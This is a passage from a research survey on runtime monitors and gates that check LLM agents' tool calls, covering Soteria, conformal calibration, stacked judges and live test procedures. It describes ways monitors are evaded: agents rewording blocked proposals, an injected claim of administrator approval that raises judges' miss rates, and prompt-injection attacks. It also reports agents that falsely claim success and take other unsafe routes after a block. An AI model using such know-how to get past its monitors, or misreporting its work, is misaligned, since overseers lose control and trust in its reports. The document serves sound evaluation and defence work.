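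During execution, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan, and a monitor tests every tool call against the rules. The agent may depart from the plan if it breaks no rule, for instance to look up a second reservation the customer mentions. If it tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call, and the plan shows which step to take instead. A plan can also end in a refusal, so the agent has an acceptable way to finish when the policy forbids the customer's request. If a tool returns a result that contradicts the tool's description, Soteria aborts the run, because the verifier relied on that description.

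He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. They compared it with an agent that had no monitor and with three monitors that did not use verified plans: AgentSpec, NeMo Guardrails with a language model as the judge, and a monitor based on behavioural contracts. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule. Each cell gives the best result among the four alternatives, followed by Soteria's.

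| Model | Airline, 50 tasks | Retail, 114 tasks | Files and documents, 43 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Soteria broke no rules in these tests, while each alternative broke at least one. The tests counted only violations of the 98 rules that He and colleagues wrote, so they would have missed a violation of any policy clause the researchers had overlooked. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the tests do not show how well a first set of rules would handle new tasks.

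Some of the improvement in retail came from agents finishing work they would otherwise have abandoned. Without a monitor, Opus made the required change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that needed one, but it did so every time when given a plan that specified the change. But on the file tasks, Soteria reduced the share that Opus completed, whether compliantly or not, from 30.2 to 18.6 per cent.

To separate the effects of the components, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. These are again percentages completed without a violation:

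| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44 | 32 |
| With verification | 46 | 32 |
| With ready-made sub-plans as well | 50 | 38 |
| With the monitor as well | 60 | 62 |

Soteria's monitor produced the largest gain, but He and colleagues tested it only together with a plan. The nearest comparison to the monitor alone is AgentSpec, which used a translation of the same rules and reached 50 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini and 36 per cent with Gemini. Soteria did much better than AgentSpec with Gemini, which suggests that the plan helped agents recover from blocks, although each system was run only once.

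The advantage was much smaller when He and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.4-mini test five times with three planning attempts instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0, with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals. AgentSpec still allowed an average of 4.4 violations per run of 50 tasks. For this model, the evidence that Soteria prevents more violations of the written rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it completes more tasks.

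Planning also takes time and can raise costs. In the airline tests, the average cost of a task rose from 3.1 to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Opus, because Soteria makes a new plan after each message from the customer. The file tasks needed only one plan each, and Opus's cost on them fell from 97 to 43 cents. Planning in the airline tests typically took between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and sometimes about 8 seconds, which is tolerable in a conversation about a refund but far too slow for an aircraft in a dive.

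### Whether blocking reduces completed work

Sah and colleagues introduced the term "verifier tax" to mean extra conversation and computation, not a drop in the number of tasks an agent finishes when its actions are blocked. They tested two fairly small models on airline and retail tasks, with and without a verifier that knew the policy. The same language model planned, acted and judged its own proposals.

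| Model and tasks | Completed without verifier | Completed with verifier | Completed within policy, without → with | Tokens used with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

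The verifier hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed. Some of the extra tokens went to a planning stage that the simpler agents lacked, so checking alone would have used fewer. Dantas and colleagues, whose survey covers this study, attribute the low rate of safe completion to agents finding other unsafe routes, but Sah and colleagues mostly describe agents that stalled or repeated themselves after a block.

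However, blocks were not the main reason for failure. Agents completed 21.3 per cent of runs with no rejections or tool errors, and 18.7 per cent of runs with rejections but no tool errors. These agents would have failed most of their tasks anyway, so the results are weak evidence of how well a more capable agent would recover.

*Reason Less, Verify More* reports that blocking helped GPT-4o-mini, an older model, complete more airline tasks. The paper's four gates raised the completion rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

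Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. The smaller rise in the other 24 could have been due to chance. Success also rose with the stronger GPT-5.2, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but nobody repeated that test.

The two studies differ in what the blocked actions would have done. Both count a task as complete if the database is correct at the end. If the agent cancels a reservation that the policy protects, it silently leaves the database wrong, so a gate that blocks the cancellation keeps the task achievable. But if the agent makes a permitted change without first asking the customer to confirm, the database can still end up correct. Blocking that change makes the run safer but no more likely to count as complete. In the study by Sah and colleagues, almost all the tasks that agents completed involved violations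 that left the database correct.

Blocking an action gives an agent a chance to recover, but the agent may still fail. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. The gates also varied in accuracy, and the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which made 161 blocks, none of them wrong.

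Gates also help less when the tools already enforce the policy. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, and in a small retail test, the success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent when gates were added, a difference that could be chance. Most of the fall came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

The comparison monitors in the Soteria tests followed a similar pattern. Across three monitors and four models, the share of tasks completed within the rules was higher than without a monitor in 7 of 12 airline comparisons, but lower in 11 of 12 retail comparisons. Most of these figures come from single runs, and many of the differences are small. The results still support adding gates first to tools that accept forbidden changes without returning an error, where a block can prevent the violation and still allow the agent to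 complete the task.

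## Measuring whether the monitor works

Because blocking unsafe actions does not ensure safe completion, testers need to measure what happens to whole tasks as well as to single actions.

### Error rates for actions and for tasks

Four measures cover most of what a tester needs:

- The miss rate is the share of violating actions that the monitor lets through.
- The false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it blocks.
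- Task-level safety is the share of tasks in which no violation takes effect.
- Safe task success is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a violation.

Dantas and colleagues treat safe task success as the main test of enforcement. A disk agent that never deletes anything scores zero on this measure, even though it scores 100 per cent for task-level safety. An ordinary completion rate is also inadequate, because it includes tasks that the agent completed by breaking the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counted a customer-service task as a success only if the agent completed it and also complied on six measures of how it did the work. On retail tasks, this requirement lowered one agent's success rate from 68 to 16 per cent and another's from 79 to 58 per cent.

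The same word can have different meanings in published results. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for example, defines "utility" as the share of harmless runs that the gate allows, not the share of tasks the agent completes.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. If one action in 1,000 violates a constraint, a monitor that allows everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time and misses every violation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a checker accepts work that is wrong.

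### How small error rates add up

Suppose a gate wrongly blocks 1 per cent of compliant actions, and a task needs 50 of them. Assume that the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one action makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one false block is then:

- 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The gate would interrupt about 39 per cent of tasks. Misses add up in the same way. If the miss rate is 10 per cent and the agent proposes three violating actions, the chance that at least one gets through, again assuming independence, is:

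- 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

Independence of errors is often a poor assumption. The three proposals might be three wordings of the same deletion, and a judge that misses one would probably miss the others. If the judge always gave all three the same verdict, the chance of a violation would be only 10 per cent. With no assumption about how the errors are related, the chance of a violation could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent, and the chance of an interruption from 1 to 50 per cent. An agent that rewords its proposals until one passes could also raise the miss rate.

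How much an interruption disrupts a task depends on what the system does next. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that approves actions for the company's coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, if errors are independent, it would interrupt about 18 per cent of tasks with 50 compliant actions. The agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way, so most false blocks lead to a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person.

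Rarity also affects how far people can trust an alarm. Suppose one action in 1,000 violates a constraint, and a judge detects 95 per cent of violations and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of compliant actions. In 100,000 actions, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Compliant actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are correct. This calculation does not require independence, because it uses only averages. A person who reviews every alarm will see more than ten false ones for each real one.

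### Combining several monitors

Engineers often stack monitors, hoping that the combined miss rate will be the product of the individual rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which a monitor should have blocked 560. The monitors were a set of 174 pattern-matching rules and four language-model judges.

Two judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the violations, and both missed the same 5.2 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only 1.1 per cent. The judges tended to miss the same cases, but it is unclear from the data whether they shared a weakness or those cases were simply hard. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

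A monitor's score when tested alone also did not predict how much it would add to other monitors. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. One judge referred 47 of the 560 violations to a person, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether such referrals counted as catches or misses. A tester should count them as catches only if somebody will review them.

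These results probably overstate how well the rules work. Developers had tuned them on 300 of the actions and patched them after seeing failures on others. On a separate set from unfamiliar areas, the rules missed 52.9 per cent of violations. The tests also didn't include attackers trying to get past the monitors.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

A judge usually gives each action a score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Suppose a judge gives only three scores, with these invented results:

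| Score | Share of violating actions | Share of compliant actions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

A gate that blocks only actions with high scores misses 40 per cent of violations and blocks 5 per cent of compliant actions. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 10 per cent of violations and blocks 30 per cent of compliant actions. Blocking everything misses no violations but blocks every compliant action. These points lie on a trade-off curve called an ROC curve. A gate can reach the points in between by blocking some actions at random. For instance, blocking a random half of the actions with medium scores, along with all those with high scores, misses 25 per cent of violations and blocks 17.5 per cent of compliant actions.

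No rule that uses only this score can do better, because it can only choose how often to block actions at each score. Removing one percentage point of misses adds about 0.08 points of false blocks among high scores, 0.83 among medium scores and 7 among low scores. Blocking high scores first, then medium, then low therefore adds the fewest false blocks, and the curve follows that order. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray applies the general form of this argument, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, to gates. The argument covers any wrapper around the judge that adds no information.

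New information can improve the curve by separating actions that have the same score. Suppose the gate also checks the backup catalogue, and that among medium-scoring deletions, all the compliant ones have a backup and none of the violating ones do. If the gate blocks all high-scoring deletions, plus medium-scoring ones that lack a backup, misses stay at 10 per cent and false blocks fall from 30 to 5 per cent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly advises giving a judge evidence that the agent did not use.

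The extra information helps only if the judge uses it well. Anthropic found that its classifier was worse at catching the agent's unauthorised actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the tools' results. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and lets the agent's own framing influence the verdict.

The same classifier's quick first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless calls and missed 6.6 per cent of real dangerous actions. Adding a second stage, which uses step-by-step reasoning to reconsider whatever the first one flags, cut false blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Because the sample contained only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

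The second stage can improve the curve even though it reads the same text as the first. The text limits how well any judge can do, but a judge that answers immediately may fall well short of that limit.

### Calibrating a threshold

Conformal calibration uses examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average miss rate below a set limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, set out the general method. To apply it to a gate, an engineer collects n violating actions and has the judge score them. For each possible threshold, k is the number of these actions that the gate would miss. The engineer chooses the highest threshold for which:

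- (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the limit on the miss rate. With 99 examples and a limit of 5 per cent, the gate may miss at most four of them. If the next violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if its score is among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 per cent.

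With only 18 examples, even a threshold that misses none of them gives 1/19, or 5.3 per cent. No threshold qualifies, so the method blocks everything. This satisfies the certificate because there are no misses, but the agent can do nothing. The certificate places no limit on false blocks, so testers should always report them beside it.

Long tasks need more examples. If an agent might propose up to 20 violations in a task, engineers can keep the chance of any miss below 5 per cent by limiting it to 0.25 per cent for each action, which takes at least 399 examples. Ray shows that they can calibrate on whole tasks instead of dividing the 5 per cent limit between actions, but they then need a representative set of tasks.

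The certificate covers the average over many possible calibrations, not each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines growths in medical images, with a 10 per cent limit on the share of each growth that the model missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so individual results often exceeded the limit.

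The certificate also fails if future violations differ from the examples. In one experiment, Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text the judges read. With the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the miss rate rose from 22.9 to 80 per cent.

The method assumes that a stricter threshold never causes more harm. This is true for a fixed list of actions, but a live agent may respond to a block by breaking a different rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail almost completely when the assumption is false. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extend the method to such cases, but engineers would still need data from runs with the gate active.

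### Twenty-three judges on fixed data

Ray had 23 language models score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. One measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen request. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better. No model did detectably better than Gemma-2-9B, which had an AUC of 0.813, but the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more.

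Calibration showed that these scores guaranteed little. Ray repeatedly calibrated the judges on half the data and tested them on the other half. With a 5 per cent limit on missed attacks, half of the 35 attacks was too few to calibrate on, so every judge's gate blocked everything. At a 10 per cent limit, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of attacks but blocked 78 per cent of legitimate requests. At 20 per cent, it missed 13.8 per cent of attacks, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4 per cent, so the test could not confirm that it met the limit.

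The judges received only short instructions, without the earlier messages and tool results that a real gate could use. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to calibrate on small samples than about how these judges would perform in use.

### Recorded runs and live runs

A recorded trace contains the actions the agent took when no gate intervened. If a gate would have blocked one of those actions, the rest of the trace may be irrelevant, because the agent would have done something else.

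Ray proves that no analysis of such recordings can fully make up for this. Two agents can have identical recorded runs and judge scores, yet after a block one stops safely while the other may propose a new violation. The gate may then have to intervene more often with the second agent, and may block more compliant actions as a result. The recordings contain no blocks, so they cannot reveal this difference. Driving research has the same problem. *WorkIng* (2026), a driving dataset from highway work zones, uses a simulator that reacts to the car, because a replay fixes the car's progress and cannot show how much of it the car gives up for safety.

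Ray also calculated exact results for a small invented case. An agent makes a proposal. If the gate allows it, the episode ends, and if the gate blocks it, the agent gets one retry. Forty per cent of first proposals receive a high score, and 80 per cent of those are violations. The rest receive a low score, and 20 per cent of those are violations. Every retry receives the same low score, but 60 per cent of retries after a high-scoring proposal are violations, compared with 2 per cent after a low-scoring one.

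The gate may let a violation through in at most 5 per cent of episodes. The table shows the smallest average number of compliant proposals the gate must block per episode to meet this limit.

| What the gate can use | Compliant proposals blocked |
|---|---|
| The current score, with one fixed threshold | 1.137 |
| The current score and whether this is a retry | 0.863 |
| The full history, including the first score | 0.551 |

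With the full history, the gate can block the retry after a high first score and allow it after a low one. Without the history, the two retries look the same, so the gate has to block many harmless ones. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, so its error rates alone don't determine how well the gate performs.

For the live experiments, Ray ran a small language-model agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions. Every episode included an attempted prompt injection.

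| Judge in the gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, strict threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

Chance could explain the fall from 45 successful attacks to 30, but not the strict gate's reduction to 4. The strict gate did this by blocking most of what the agent did. If each attack had depended on a single call, blocking calls at random at the same rate in each group of tasks would have left about 14 successful attacks. The judge's choice of calls therefore probably helped, but much of the benefit came from blocking so many. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

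Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes under each condition and compared the outcomes pair by pair. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes led the agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

That is plausible, but the agent's behaviour also varied between identical runs. Without a gate, these 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with the gate on may therefore be due to ordinary variation.

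Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the test on fixed data, did little to stop attacks in live use. At its strictest setting on banking tasks, it blocked 35 per cent of calls. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes, and the share of tasks completed fell from 41 to 33 per cent.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) found a similar gap for agents that operate a desktop computer. Their best monitor, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9 per cent of 324 recorded actions. They then used it live on 45 tasks that contained hidden hazards. The agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely without the monitor. With it, the agent still completed 28 safely, while 15 ended unsafely and the monitor stopped 2.

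There was some warning of this in the recorded actions. The monitor was only 50 per cent accurate on actions from the hazardous tasks, but the easier cases raised its average accuracy.

### A test procedure

A useful test starts with seeded violations, hazards that the testers plant so that they know the right answer. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan left each user's instruction unchanged and altered the computer. For a task to clear YouTube history, for instance, they added other browsing history that the agent should keep, then used a program to check whether it was still there. Each task also had a safe solution, so an impossible request could not explain a failure.

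The share of seeded violations that the monitor misses estimates its miss rate, but only for hazards of that kind. Even if the monitor catches all of 50 independent cases, its true miss rate could be almost 6 per cent. Some seeded violations should span several actions, since these are easy to overlook. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge on a live transaction agent caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed, and missed those that depended on the whole conversation.

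Seeding can also test human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline during a session is a good reason not to assume that a person will catch a dangerous action that a monitor refers to them.

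Compliant tasks, which measure false blocks, should include the same operations as the seeded violations, but with proper permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests each operation in four authorisation contexts. A monitor that blocks both the authorised and unauthorised versions is responding only to the operation. Ray ran a similar test using pairs that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The 7-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorised version as riskier in almost every pair, but the 3-billion-parameter judge gave both versions the same score in most pairs.

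Testers should then change the conditions, for example by purging a backup between the check and the deletion, replacing the agent's language model, adding a tool or making the instructions vague. A sharp rise in misses would mean that the earlier result depended on conditions that may not last. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's classifier on tasks that left the permitted scope unclear. The classifier missed 81 per cent of violations, compared with the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported for a different set of actions.

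The test also separated two causes of missed violations. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8 per cent never reached the classifier, because the system allowed edits to project files without a check. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of violations. Closing the coverage gap requires changing the monitor's position, but improving its judgement requires better information or a better judge.

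Testers can measure the monitor's effect on whole tasks by rerunning each task in full with the monitor on and with it off. Both runs should start from the same state, and testers should repeat the run without the monitor to see how much the results vary anyway. They should judge success from the final state of the system, because agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents reported success in 45 to 48 per cent of their failures in two groups of tasks.

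| Result with the monitor on | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Fewer violations and more safe successes | Blocked agents find acceptable alternatives |
| Fewer violations but no more safe successes | Agents stall after a block, or false blocks stop useful work |
| Many blocks but as many violations | Agents find other routes, or the monitor blocks the wrong actions |
| New violations beyond ordinary variation | Blocks push agents into different unsafe actions |

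The monitor should also be compared with one that intervenes equally often but at random, to show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right cases. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) made this comparison for a monitor that withheld doubtful answers. It withheld about a third of them, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 per cent. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1 per cent, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from selecting bad answers better than chance.

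Finally, testers should measure the delay between the monitor's reading and the action taking effect, including in the slowest cases. If the relevant fact can change within that time, the gate needs another reading or a lock. If the judge causes most of the delay, a simpler one may be enough. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, small classifiers trained for the task detected false reports of success better than language-model judges and ran 3,300 times faster.
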